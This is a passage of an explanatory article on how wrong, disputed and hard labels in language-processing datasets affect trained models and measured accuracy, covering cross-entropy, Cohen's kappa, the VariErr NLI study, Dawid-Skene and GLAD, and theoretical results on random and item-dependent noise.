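# Noisy labels and hard examples in language processing: what they do to trained models and to measured accuracy

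## How text models are trained and scored on labels

A label is the answer that a dataset records for a piece of text, such as "positive" for a film review or "spam" for an email. Developers train language-processing systems on some labelled texts and use others to measure how well the systems do. Some labels are wrong, a problem called label noise. Other texts are labelled correctly but are hard, meaning that people or models often get them wrong. Researchers who study noisy labels and hard examples want to know how they affect both the trained model and the score it receives.

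Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, for example, contains 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each labeled positive or negative, plus additional unlabeled reviews.

### Items, labels and the three sets

An item is a review without its label, and an example is an item together with its label. The label that the dataset treats as correct is called the gold label, even when it is wrong. Lecture slides from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) use "gold standard" rather than "ground truth" for such labels because people supply most of them and some annotators always disagree, even on simple tasks.

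In supervised training, a program adjusts a model until its outputs match the gold labels of a collection of examples, the training set. A large enough model could memorize those labels, so a good match is little evidence that it will work on new examples. Developers therefore run the finished model on a test set of examples not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the model's output equals the gold label. A model that matches 23,750 of 25,000 test labels has an accuracy of 95%.

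Developers choose some training settings themselves, such as how large each adjustment should be and when to stop. They try several combinations and keep the one that does best on a validation set (also called a development set), which is separate from the training and test sets. If they chose the settings using the test set, part of the resulting score would be luck, and the reported accuracy would be too high. The Stanford reviews come in only two labelled parts, so a developer might train on 20,000 of the training reviews and hold back 5,000 for validation.

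When labelled data are scarce, cross-validation lets a developer use every example for both training and testing. The developer splits the data into, say, ten parts and trains ten models, each on a different set of nine, then tests each model on the part left out and averages the results. Every example gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on it, which helps in finding wrong labels.

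A wrong label in the training set can change the model, and one in the validation set can lead the developer to keep a worse version. A wrong label in the test set distorts only the model's measured performance.

### Cross-entropy loss

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of classifying a review that calls a film hokey and its writing second-rate, then praises the cast and the music. Their classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest models that can be trained on labels. It represents the review as six numbers, including counts of positive words (three) and negative words (two). It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to a constant called the bias, which gives 0.833. The function 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = 0.833, converts that sum into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive, leaving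 0.30 for negative. Large neural networks derive their own features from the text and have far more weights, but they also output a probability for each possible label.

Training needs a number for how badly a prediction fits the gold label. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label:

loss = −ln p(recorded label)

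The loss on the mixed review is −ln 0.70, or 0.36, if the dataset labels it positive, and −ln 0.30, or 1.2, if the dataset labels it negative.

Those two values are fairly close because the model was unsure. If a model gives a glowing review a probability of 0.99 of being positive, the loss is 0.01 when the recorded label is "positive". If an annotator clicked the wrong button and recorded "negative", the model's probability for the recorded label is only 0.01, and the loss is 4.6, about 460 times as large. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the recorded label approaches zero. The largest losses therefore fall on examples whose label contradicts a confident prediction. The formula contains only the model's probability and the recorded label, so the loss is the same whether the model or the label is wrong.

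To reduce the loss, the training program uses gradient descent: it works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For logistic regression, the slope for a weight is

(predicted probability of "positive" − label) × feature value

where the label counts as 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Jurafsky and Martin follow one such step. All weights start at zero, so the model gives every review a probability of 0.5. It meets a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for positive words rises to 0.15, the weight for negative words to 0.10 and the bias to 0.05. (The rise for negative words looks odd, but later negative reviews will push that weight down.) Had the same review carried the label "negative", the three values would have been −0.15, −0.10 and −0.05. At this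 starting point a wrong label produces a step of exactly the same size in the opposite direction.

The program usually averages the slopes over a batch of examples, perhaps 512 or 1,024, and the correct labels offset the wrong ones to a degree that depends on how confident the model already is. Suppose a model gives each of 100 plainly positive reviews a probability of 0.99 of being positive, but one of them is labelled "negative" by mistake. The 99 correct examples have a combined loss of about 1.0, against 4.6 for the mislabelled one. Each correct example pulls the bias upwards with a strength of 0.01, for a total of 0.99, and the mislabelled one pulls it downwards with the same total strength.

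### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Most current text models are already language models before they are trained on a labelled dataset, so their weights don't start at zero or at random values. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from those before it, and the program applies the same cross-entropy loss to the token that actually comes next. Nobody has to annotate the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

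Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. To build a film-review classifier, a developer can attach a small output layer to the pretrained network and train it on labelled reviews, keeping the rest of the network fixed or adjusting it slightly. A language model can also classify text without fine-tuning. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. This method requires no training labels, but measuring its accuracy still requires a labelled test set.

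In a later draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) list three stages of training that chat assistants go through after pretraining. The first is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with responses. The loss covers only the response tokens. A labelled film review can be used here too, with an instruction to classify its sentiment and "Negative" as the response. If the label is wrong, the model learns to produce a wrong response. The second stage is preference alignment, which trains the model to favour the better of two responses. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems with a clear right answer and is rewarded for correct answers.

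### Where labels come from

The labels for the Stanford film reviews come from the reviewers' own ratings. Maas, Daly, Pham and colleagues (2011), who introduced the dataset in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, note that many online documents already come with star ratings. A review with at most four points out of ten counts as negative, one with at least seven counts as positive, and the dataset excludes those in between. Such labels cost almost nothing, but excluding lukewarm reviews makes the task easier than judging film reviews in general. The rating also records what the reviewer thought of the film, which the text may express badly.

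For most tasks, people have to read and label the items. Human readers pick up a great deal that word lists miss. *Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002), an early paper on classifying film reviews, gives the example "How could anyone sit through this movie?", in which no single word is obviously negative. Traditionally, the labelers were paid, trained annotators, and fields such as law and medicine still rely on experts, who are expensive and few. Crowd workers, members of the public who do small paid tasks online, are cheaper. They follow written guidelines that may spell out each step and the pitfalls to avoid. Since any one worker may be careless or confused, dataset makers often collect several labels for each item and take the majority's choice as the gold label.

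Distant supervision uses a database instead of human readers to label text. If the database lists Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace, a program searches a collection of text for sentences that mention both Curie and Warsaw, and labels each one as stating where she was born. The program can label millions of sentences this way, but it would mislabel a sentence about a lecture Curie gave in Warsaw.

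Language models now also do much of the labelling. Developers prompt a model with an item and the guidelines once meant for crowd workers, and store the output as the label. Models also write whole instruction-tuning examples, including both the questions and the responses. The same training sets also include older human labels. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers take existing datasets and use templates to turn each text and its gold label into an instruction and a response. Any errors in the original dataset carry over into the new examples.

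For preference alignment, the label is a comparison. A human or language model annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The chosen response need not be good. In one pair from a widely used preference dataset, the prompt asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, since tomatoes are fruits. The rejected response is just "Yes", while the chosen one begins with an admission of not really knowing, then claims that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies. Jurafsky and Martin remark that such data still seem to help, so long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Annotators can also rank several responses at once. A ranking of four yields six pairs, so an annotator who ranks the worst response first but orders the rest correctly gets three pairs wrong.

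The last source is an answer key, the gold answers to a set of problems. One arithmetic problem in the textbook asks how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8, and the answer in the key is 48. During reinforcement learning, a verifier, usually a program, compares the model's final answer with the key to determine whether the model receives a reward. Developers score finished models in much the same way on benchmarks, which are shared test sets for comparing systems. When a task has no single right answer, as in translation or open conversation, people or other language models judge the output instead.

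### Annotator agreement and Cohen's kappa

A dataset's makers can rarely check every gold label against the truth, since the labels are often the best evidence of the truth that they have. What they can check is whether two annotators, working separately, give the same items the same labels. Suppose that two annotators, A and B, each mark the same 100 film reviews:

| | B: positive | B: negative | Total for A |
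|---|---|---|---|
| **A: positive** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **A: negative** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **Total for B** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 reviews, an observed agreement of 0.80. Some of that would arise even if neither of them read a word. A marks half of the reviews positive and B marks 60%, so if they handed out their marks at random in those proportions, both would say "positive" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the reviews and both would say "negative" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The expected chance agreement is therefore 0.50. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually fill:

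κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and negative values mean less than that.

The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If both annotators mark 90 of 100 reviews as positive, but each picks a different ten as negative, they again agree on 80 reviews, all of them positive. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa falls to −0.11. Accuracy has the same weakness as raw agreement. Jurafsky and Martin describe a million tweets, 100 of them about a certain brand of pie, and a classifier that marks every tweet "not about pie". Its accuracy is 99.99%, but it finds none of the 100 tweets about the pie.

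Researchers have not settled on how high kappa should be. On one well-known scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, but its inventors gave no evidence for the cut-offs. Kappa depends on the number of possible labels as well as on how careful the annotators are. If two annotators are each right 85% of the time, make their mistakes independently and use two equally common labels, kappa is 0.49. With ten equally common labels and the same accuracy, it is 0.69. For more than two annotators, researchers mainly use the related measures Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's alpha can also be used when some annotators skipped items.

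All of these statistics measure consistency, so two annotators who share a misreading of the guidelines can reach a kappa of 1 while mislabelling every case it affects. A low kappa can come from careless work or from reviews that a careful reader could fairly label either way.

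## Wrong labels, disputed labels and hard items

Annotators may disagree because someone was careless, because the text fairly supports two labels, or because it has a single right answer that is hard to find. Each case calls for a different remedy, so the terms need exact definitions.

A label is wrong if it differs from the correct label. Wrongness is a property of an example, meaning an item paired with its label, so a dataset's maker can fix it by changing the label. Human label variation is disagreement in which more than one label is defensible. It is a property of the item itself, so replacing one defensible gold label with another does not remove it. Difficulty is a property of an item relative to a group of people or a particular model. An item is hard for them if they often get it wrong, which presupposes that it has a right answer.

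### Four short texts

A film review reads, "Warm, funny and beautifully acted. I have already booked to see it again." If an annotator marks it "negative", the only problem is that the label is wrong. Other annotators would mark it "positive", and so would the same annotator on a second look.

One disputed item comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task behind much of the research on disagreement. The annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The premise describes traditional boats gliding through the water, "guided by their experienced pilots", and the hypothesis is "There is a lack of experienced pilots for these low-drafted craft." *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) reports that 48 of 100 crowd workers chose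 contradiction, 45 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. Contradiction is defensible because there seems to be no lack of experienced pilots if the boats have them, but so is neutral, because other boats could be idle for lack of one. The seven votes for entailment look like mistakes, so a single item can attract both variation and error.

The premise "None of the twelve jurors failed to vote against acquittal" contradicts the hypothesis "At least one juror voted to acquit," because if no juror failed to vote against acquittal, all twelve voted against it. Many readers will lose count of the negatives. If 40 of 100 annotators chose entailment, the votes would look much like those on the boats example, but the 40 would be mistaken.

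People can easily tell that the reviewer in the last text disliked the film: "The cast is superb, the score is lovely, every shot is gorgeous, and I walked out after twenty minutes." A classifier that counts positive and negative words finds three positive ones and no negative ones, so it labels the review positive. A large language model classifies it correctly, so calling an item hard for models makes little sense without naming the model. The word-counting classifier would have a high loss on both this review and the mislabelled rave review, although only the rave's label is wrong.

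### The argument that disagreement is information

The argument against reducing annotators' votes to a single majority label runs as follows:

1. If every item had one correct label and annotators merely slipped now and then, minority votes would be rare, and about equally rare on every item, however many people voted.
2. On many items the minority is large, and it stays large as more people vote.
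3. People in the minority can give reasons that other competent readers accept.
4. On such items, then, the spread of votes is a fact about the item, and a single gold label discards it.

Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested the second premise in 2019 by having 50 crowd workers label each of nearly 500 NLI items. According to Choi's summary, disagreement persisted as more annotators were added, and noise around a single true label could not explain it. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, then collected 100 labels per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, is the source of the votes on the boats. It covers 3,113 items from SNLI and MNLI, two standard NLI datasets, and 1,532 from a third, αNLI. For SNLI and MNLI, they chose only items on which the majority label had won three of the five original votes. ChaosNLI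 therefore contains many examples of persistent disagreement but can't be used to estimate how common it is in ordinary data.

The first premise has a gap, because people make more mistakes on hard items than on easy ones. The jurors example would still divide annotators if a thousand of them voted. A large, stable minority rules out carelessness that is equally common on every item, but it doesn't rule out mistakes caused by an item's difficulty.

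Choi's own study found that ChaosNLI hypotheses containing words such as "not", "few", "most" and "only" divided annotators slightly more than other hypotheses. But the type of logical structure accounted for only 3.3 to 3.6% of the variance in how widely votes were spread, so trouble with logical words is probably not the main source of the disagreement. Other kinds of difficulty could still be the main source, and a sample that contains only low-agreement items may understate the effect of logical words.

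The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that the minority has good reasons. Barbara Plank, who introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022, is among the researchers who treat much disagreement as information about items and annotators. But annotators also misread sentences, misunderstand instructions and click the wrong button, and a dataset that keeps every vote keeps those mistakes too. Vote counts alone cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from good reasons and how much from mistakes, because they don't record why annotators chose their labels.

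### VariErr NLI

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected annotators' reasons for their labels. Four annotators (computational linguistics students and the paper's first author) labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgments in total.

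The study counts a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. In one item, the premise is that missionaries made little effort to convert local people, and the hypothesis is that they helped to convert them. One annotator chose entailment as well as contradiction, explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker. In the second round, all four annotators, including the one who wrote the explanation, rejected it.

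The 500 items received 878 labels in the first round, counting each label once per item. The annotators who gave them later rejected 129, an error rate of 14.7%. The remaining 749 labels average 1.5 per item, so much of the disagreement survived. Choi gives figures by item for 498 of the 500. Of the 333 items that had more than one label in the first round, 117 contained at least one error. In the other 216, about two thirds, every label still had the support of at least one annotator who had given it.

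The error rate depends on who judges the labels. In one item, the premise gives the price of a newspaper insert as perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction but later rejected that label, since a low price for some inserts does not exclude a high price for others. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. The study counts the label as an error, but it would pass if the test were acceptance by at least two other annotators. Of the 878 labels, 236 (27%) would fail that test.

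A second look can also be as unreliable as the first. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) describes people who marked metaphors in texts and withdrew some of their marks when asked again four to eight weeks later. The paper treats these as hard cases on which people resolve their doubts inconsistently. Some of the 129 disowned labels may be hard cases too. An annotator who misreads a sentence the same way twice, on the other hand, will defend a wrong label. All 500 items came from a set chosen for low agreement, so 14.7% is not an estimate for NLI data in general.

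Labels that few annotators choose are often valid. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious by several methods and counted the errors in each top 100, where a random order would place about 15. When they ranked labels by the 100 crowd votes per item in ChaosNLI, rarest first, the top 100 contained 35 errors, so the other 65 labels were valid. The top 100 contained 47 errors when the ranking used the other three annotators' judgments of the explanations, and 46 when it used GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that also read the explanations.

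In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same judgments with methods survey researchers use for unreliable answers. They compared two definitions of error. A label is an error under the first if it differs from the consensus, meaning the label whose explanations won the most approval, and under the second if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. They also classed an item as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it.

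Ambiguity multiplied the odds of an error by nine when errors were measured against the consensus. For a typical annotator, the error rate rose from about 6% of labels to about 35%. But ambiguity lowered the odds of an error by about a third when errors were measured against annotators' own later judgment. People who gave an unpopular label on an ambiguous item mostly stood by it. Both results partly reflect how Chew and colleagues defined ambiguity. On an item with two accepted labels, anyone who chose the less popular one counts as wrong by the consensus. An annotator who stands by an unpopular label also helps to make the item count as ambiguous.

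The analysis also estimates how much the annotators' judgments varied with the person and with the item, as standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Whether annotators rejected their own label depended heavily on the annotator (1.19) and hardly at all on the item (0.05), though with only four annotators, one unusually self-critical person could produce that pattern. When they judged everyone's explanations, the judge (1.08) and the item (0.97) mattered about equally. The pairing of judge and explanation author mattered less (0.48), and the author's identity mattered very little (0.13).

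Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual standards of truth better than a single shared one. Their criterion for that conclusion was that differences between authors and between pairings should be much larger than differences between items, but they are smaller. A more cautious reading is that some items divide everyone and some judges are stricter than others.

Annotators sometimes read a text the same way but label it differently. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the VariErr explanations by type of reasoning and found annotators who gave similar reasons for different labels. For example, two people may both notice that the premise never mentions something, but one chooses neutral and the other contradiction. A clearer guideline could remove that disagreement. The annotators also had lasting habits, with one choosing neutral for 44%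 of labels and another for nearly 60%.

The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, which is a lot for 500 items. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) instead used four open language models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, to write and judge the explanations. To test the results, they removed the flagged labels from the VariErr data and trained small classifiers on the distribution of labels that remained for each item. They then compared the classifiers' predictions with ChaosNLI's 100 votes on other items.

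Removing the errors that the human annotators had admitted made the predictions worse. For the classifier BERT, F1 (a score similar to accuracy) fell from 0.584 to 0.550, and the distance between the predicted and actual vote distributions rose from 0.170 to 0.251. When Zuo and colleagues removed the labels that language models had rejected, F1 rose in all 24 combinations of classifier, model and prompt, but the distance shrank in only one of them.

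That does not show that the annotators were wrong to reject their own labels. Removing one of an item's two labels gives the other all the probability, whereas the votes of 100 people are nearly always spread over more than one label. Those votes also include mistakes that nobody has removed.

### How repeated labels reveal reliability and difficulty

Most datasets don't include written reasons for their labels, but many have several labels per item, and the pattern of agreement can be used to learn about both the annotators and the items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman imagine a dataset of easy items, on which everyone agrees, and hard ones, on which each annotator tosses a coin. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and use both labels equally often, which gives a kappa of 0.8. Coin-tossers agree half the time, so the 100 disagreements imply roughly 100 more hard items on which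 the annotators agreed by chance. Allowing for random variation, up to about 14% of the agreed labels could be accidental.

Five annotators who label by tossing coins will all agree on only about one item in 16. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa may be only about 0.64, but at the same level of confidence no more than 5% of the unanimous labels are due to chance. The unanimous labels are therefore cleaner in the dataset with the lower kappa.

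A majority vote also treats all annotators as equally reliable. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a procedure in 1979 that estimates each annotator's reliability and each item's correct label together, without any answer key. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, set out its two alternating steps. One estimates how often each annotator gives each label to items of each true class, using the current guesses about the items. The other revises those guesses:

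P(class k | labels) ∝ P(class k) × the product, over annotators, of P(that annotator's label | class k)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that A, B and C each label the same 100 film reviews, and that the majority label serves as the first guess at the correct one. The majority labels 50 reviews positive and 50 negative. A agrees with it on 49 of the positive reviews and 49 of the negative ones, so A's estimated accuracy is 0.98 on both. B and C each agree with it on 45 of the positive reviews but only 40 of the negative ones, so their estimated accuracies are 0.90 and 0.80, and they appear to mislabel negative reviews as positive more often than the reverse.

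A marked one review negative, while B and C marked it positive. The two possibilities compare as follows:

positive: 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0081

negative: 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.0196

The probability that the review is positive is 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.0196) = 0.29. The procedure overrules the majority, because A is seldom wrong and the other two often call negative reviews positive. The same calculation for every pattern of votes gives:

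| Labels from A, B, C | Reviews | Majority | Probability of "positive" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 39 | positive | 0.999 |
| + + − | 5 | positive | 0.965 |
| + − + | 5 | positive | 0.965 |
| − + + | 1 | positive | 0.292 |
| + − − | 1 | negative | 0.434 |
| − + − | 10 | negative | 0.011 |
| − − + | 10 | negative | 0.011 |
| − − − | 29 | negative | 0.0003 |

In the next round, the disputed review counts as 0.29 of a positive review and 0.71 of a negative one. A's estimated accuracy on positive reviews rises to 0.989, while B's and C's estimated accuracy on negative reviews falls to 0.786. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting guesses.

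The multiplication is valid only if annotators make their mistakes independently once the true class is fixed. If B and C had skimmed the same reviews and made the same mistakes, they would have outvoted A each time, and the procedure would have rated A as unreliable. The procedure also assumes a single correct label, so it treats an annotator with a consistent but unusual reading as error-prone. Finally, it assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item of a class, however hard the item is.

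GLAD, short for "generative model of labels, abilities, and difficulties", adds a number for each item. Jacob Whitehill and colleagues introduced it in 2009. For two classes, the probability that annotator i labels item j correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

where αᵢ is the annotator's ability and βⱼ, always positive, is the item's easiness. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2 and 73% of the time when β is 0.5. With an ability of 0.5, the figures are 73% and 56%. As β approaches zero, everyone's chance approaches 50%. An ability of zero means guessing, and a negative one means that the annotator is wrong more often than right. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, uses similar formulas.

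GLAD estimates abilities, difficulties and correct labels by the same kind of alternation. If the able annotators favour one answer and the weaker ones are split, the item looks hard but answerable. If the able ones are split too, the estimate of β is close to zero. That would happen with the boats, where both answers are defensible, and with a question so hard that even the best annotators are guessing. GLAD has no separate parameter for ambiguity, so it treats both cases as extremely difficult items.

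### Why one label per item is not enough

Many datasets record only one label per item, which leaves no agreement to analyse. For any given item, the probability of recording a label r is

P(r) = the sum, over classes c, of P(r | correct label is c) × P(correct label is c)

Single labels are evidence only about the left-hand side, and many combinations on the right give the same total. Suppose annotators mark a certain kind of review "negative" 30% of the time. These reviews could all be positive but so confusing that people misread them 30% of the time, or people could always read them correctly and 30% really are negative. A dataset with one label per review would look the same in both cases, however many reviews it contained.

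*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives an example in which annotators record three classes with probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. Two explanations reproduce these probabilities exactly, given suitable patterns of confusion between the classes. In one, the classes are correct with probabilities of about 0.18, 0.59 and 0.23, and annotators recognise them 80%, 60% and 50% of the time. In the other, the probabilities are about 0.13, 0.70 and 0.17, and the recognition rates are 70%, 60% and 80%.

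More labels per item can resolve this. With two classes, there are three unknowns: the share of items that are truly positive, the error rate on positive items and the error rate on negative ones. One label per item gives only one measurable quantity, the share of "positive" labels. Three labels per item give three, because the analyst can count how often none, one, two or all of them are positive, and only three of those four shares are independent, since they add up to 1. For C classes, Nguyen and colleagues show that at least 2C − 1 labels per item are necessary, which means five for NLI and 1,999 for a task with 1,000 classes.

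*InstanT* (2023) states a milder condition, under which three labels are enough for any number of classes if each label is "informative". A label is informative if no true class produces a pattern of recorded labels that a mixture of the other classes could also produce. Nguyen and colleagues object that this becomes harder to guarantee as the number of classes grows.

Both results assume that an item's annotators are all trying to record the same correct label. If they instead follow different defensible readings, their votes look like random errors at a high rate, and extra votes do not help. VariErr could separate errors from defensible readings because its annotators gave reasons for their labels and then judged those reasons.

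Since few developers can pay for five labels per item, Nguyen and colleagues propose using the labels of an item's nearest neighbours, on the assumption that annotators label similar items similarly. This can fail with text, because sentences such as "I would see it again" and "I would not see it again" differ by one word but should have opposite labels.

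## Random, class-dependent and item-dependent noise

Two datasets that each have 20% wrong labels can harm a model in very different ways, for example if annotators make mistakes at random in one but only on sarcastic reviews in the other. Theorists therefore model which labels are wrong as well as how many, and they mostly use three patterns.

Under random noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, regardless of the text or its class, and each wrong class is equally likely. Under class-dependent noise, the chance of error depends on the true class, so annotators might mislabel negative reviews more often than positive ones. Under item-dependent noise, the chance of error depends on the particular text. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) also let it depend on the annotator.

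A transition matrix gives the probability that annotators record each true class as each other class. For film reviews it might look like this:

| True class | Recorded as positive | Recorded as negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Negative** | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Each row adds up to 1. If 600 of 1,000 reviews are truly positive and 400 are negative, annotators mislabel 60 of the positive reviews and 120 of the negative ones, a noise rate of 18%. With random noise at 20%, both diagonal cells would be 0.80 and the other two would be 0.20. For the three NLI classes, the diagonal cells would still be 0.80, and each of the six other cells would be 0.10.

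Item-dependent noise needs a separate matrix for every item, as in *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024). A plainly enthusiastic review might have an error probability of 0.01 and a sarcastic one 0.40. Averaging over all the reviews in a class gives a single row again, but hides which reviews are more likely to be mislabeled. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) therefore requires the two classes' error probabilities to add up to less than 1 for every item, so that the recorded label is evidence about the true label of each item, not just on average.

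### What random flips cost

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced the standard model of random noise for two classes. Each label flips with probability η (the Greek letter eta), independently of the others, and η is below one half. Suppose a classifier gets a share e of the true labels wrong. It disagrees with a recorded label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label has flipped:

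disagreement = (1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower expected disagreement with the noisy labels, so the ranking of classifiers stays the same. At η = 0.5 the term with e vanishes, because the noisy labels are then independent of the true ones.

The differences between classifiers do shrink. Take two classifiers with true errors of 5% and 15%. With 20% noise they disagree with 23% and 29% of the recorded labels, so a gap of ten percentage points has become six. With 40% noise the figures are 41% and 43%. Chance variation in a measured percentage falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap of six points as reliably as one of ten takes (10/6)² = 2.8 times as many. In general, the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)²:

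| Noise rate | Remaining signal, 1 − 2η | Data needed, relative to no shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves a guarantee of this form. Suppose a learner chooses, from H candidate classifiers, the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels, and one of the candidates is perfect. The chosen classifier has a true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

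2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

For 1,000 candidates, 5% error and 99% confidence, that comes to about 27,000 examples at 20% noise and 244,000 at 40%. Fewer may be enough in practice, but no method can remove the dependence on η. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)² even for a learner that receives them as quantum states, which are at least as informative as ordinary examples.

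The result also depends on the learner combining evidence from many examples. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes a learner that doesn't do this. It looks for a rule of the form "positive if all these conditions hold", starting with every possible condition and deleting any that a positive example violates. A single negative example mislabeled as positive can make it permanently delete a correct condition. A learner that counts how often positive examples violate each condition tolerates such errors, because one error hardly changes a count. If it can estimate the noise rate η, it can also correct the counts. Some training methods correct the loss in a similar way, using an estimated transition matrix.

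All this assumes that flips are independent and equally likely on every item, that data are plentiful, and that the learner minimises the number of disagreements with the labels (the 0-1 loss). Angluin and Laird showed that finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general. Developers instead minimise cross-entropy or another substitute. Under random flips at rate η, a flexible model trained with cross-entropy on enough data predicts η + (1 − 2η)p for an item whose true probability of being positive is p. This is on the same side of one half as p, so the model still chooses the same label. A logistic regression with few features may be too rigid to produce these flattened probabilities.

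The independence assumption matters a lot if someone is tampering with the data. Diochnos presents a theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li about an adversary who can replace both the text and the label of randomly selected examples. A learner can guarantee a true error below ε only if the rate of tampering is below ε/(1 + ε). For an error below 5%, that limit is 4.8% of the examples, whereas a learner can tolerate random label flips at any rate below 50%.

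### When noise changes the best classifier

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) states that the best classifier stays the same if and only if the noise leaves the most likely class of every item unchanged, so noise can be tolerable without being random. With three classes, random noise meets this condition at rates below two thirds, since each wrong class then gets less than a third of the labels. In two-class tasks where each text has one definite class, item-dependent noise meets it if every item's error probability is below one half, a pattern known as Massart noise.

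Class-dependent noise can violate the condition on uncertain items. Suppose a review's text leaves some doubt about its class, and a fraction p of reviews with that text are positive. Under the matrix above, annotators record 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p of them as positive, which exceeds one half when p exceeds one third. A model that fits the recorded labels perfectly will then call a review positive when p is 0.4, which is wrong 60% of the time, and more data will not help. When p is close to 0 or 1, the model still predicts the more likely class.

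Zhu and colleagues measure how much evidence survives on each item. For two classes, their relative signal strength is

(noisy probability of "positive" − ½) / (true probability of "positive" − ½)

or zero if that is negative. Random noise gives 1 − 2η on every item. Item-dependent noise can leave the full signal on one review and none on another, and the signal is zero wherever the noise has changed the most likely label.

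Suppose the signal is stronger than some value κ on all but a share s of the items. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner restricted to the noisy labels of a two-class task has an extra error of at least s/2, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/(κ√n) as the number of examples n grows. They also prove that a learner that ignores the noise and minimises its disagreements with the recorded labels has an extra error of at most s, plus a term that shrinks almost as fast. Ignoring the noise is therefore close to the best a learner can do without further knowledge of it. The proof assumes that the best classifier for the noisy labels is among the candidates, and it again uses the 0-1 loss.

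### Hard cases that spoil easy items

The bound quantifies the loss from items with no signal, but not whether those items can also make a model fail on others that everyone finds easy. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, studied that question using the model of annotation in which annotators agree on easy items and toss coins on hard ones. In their version, each annotator's coin may be biased towards the label that annotator prefers. The hard case bias is the share of easy test items that a trained model misclassifies because hard cases were in its training data.

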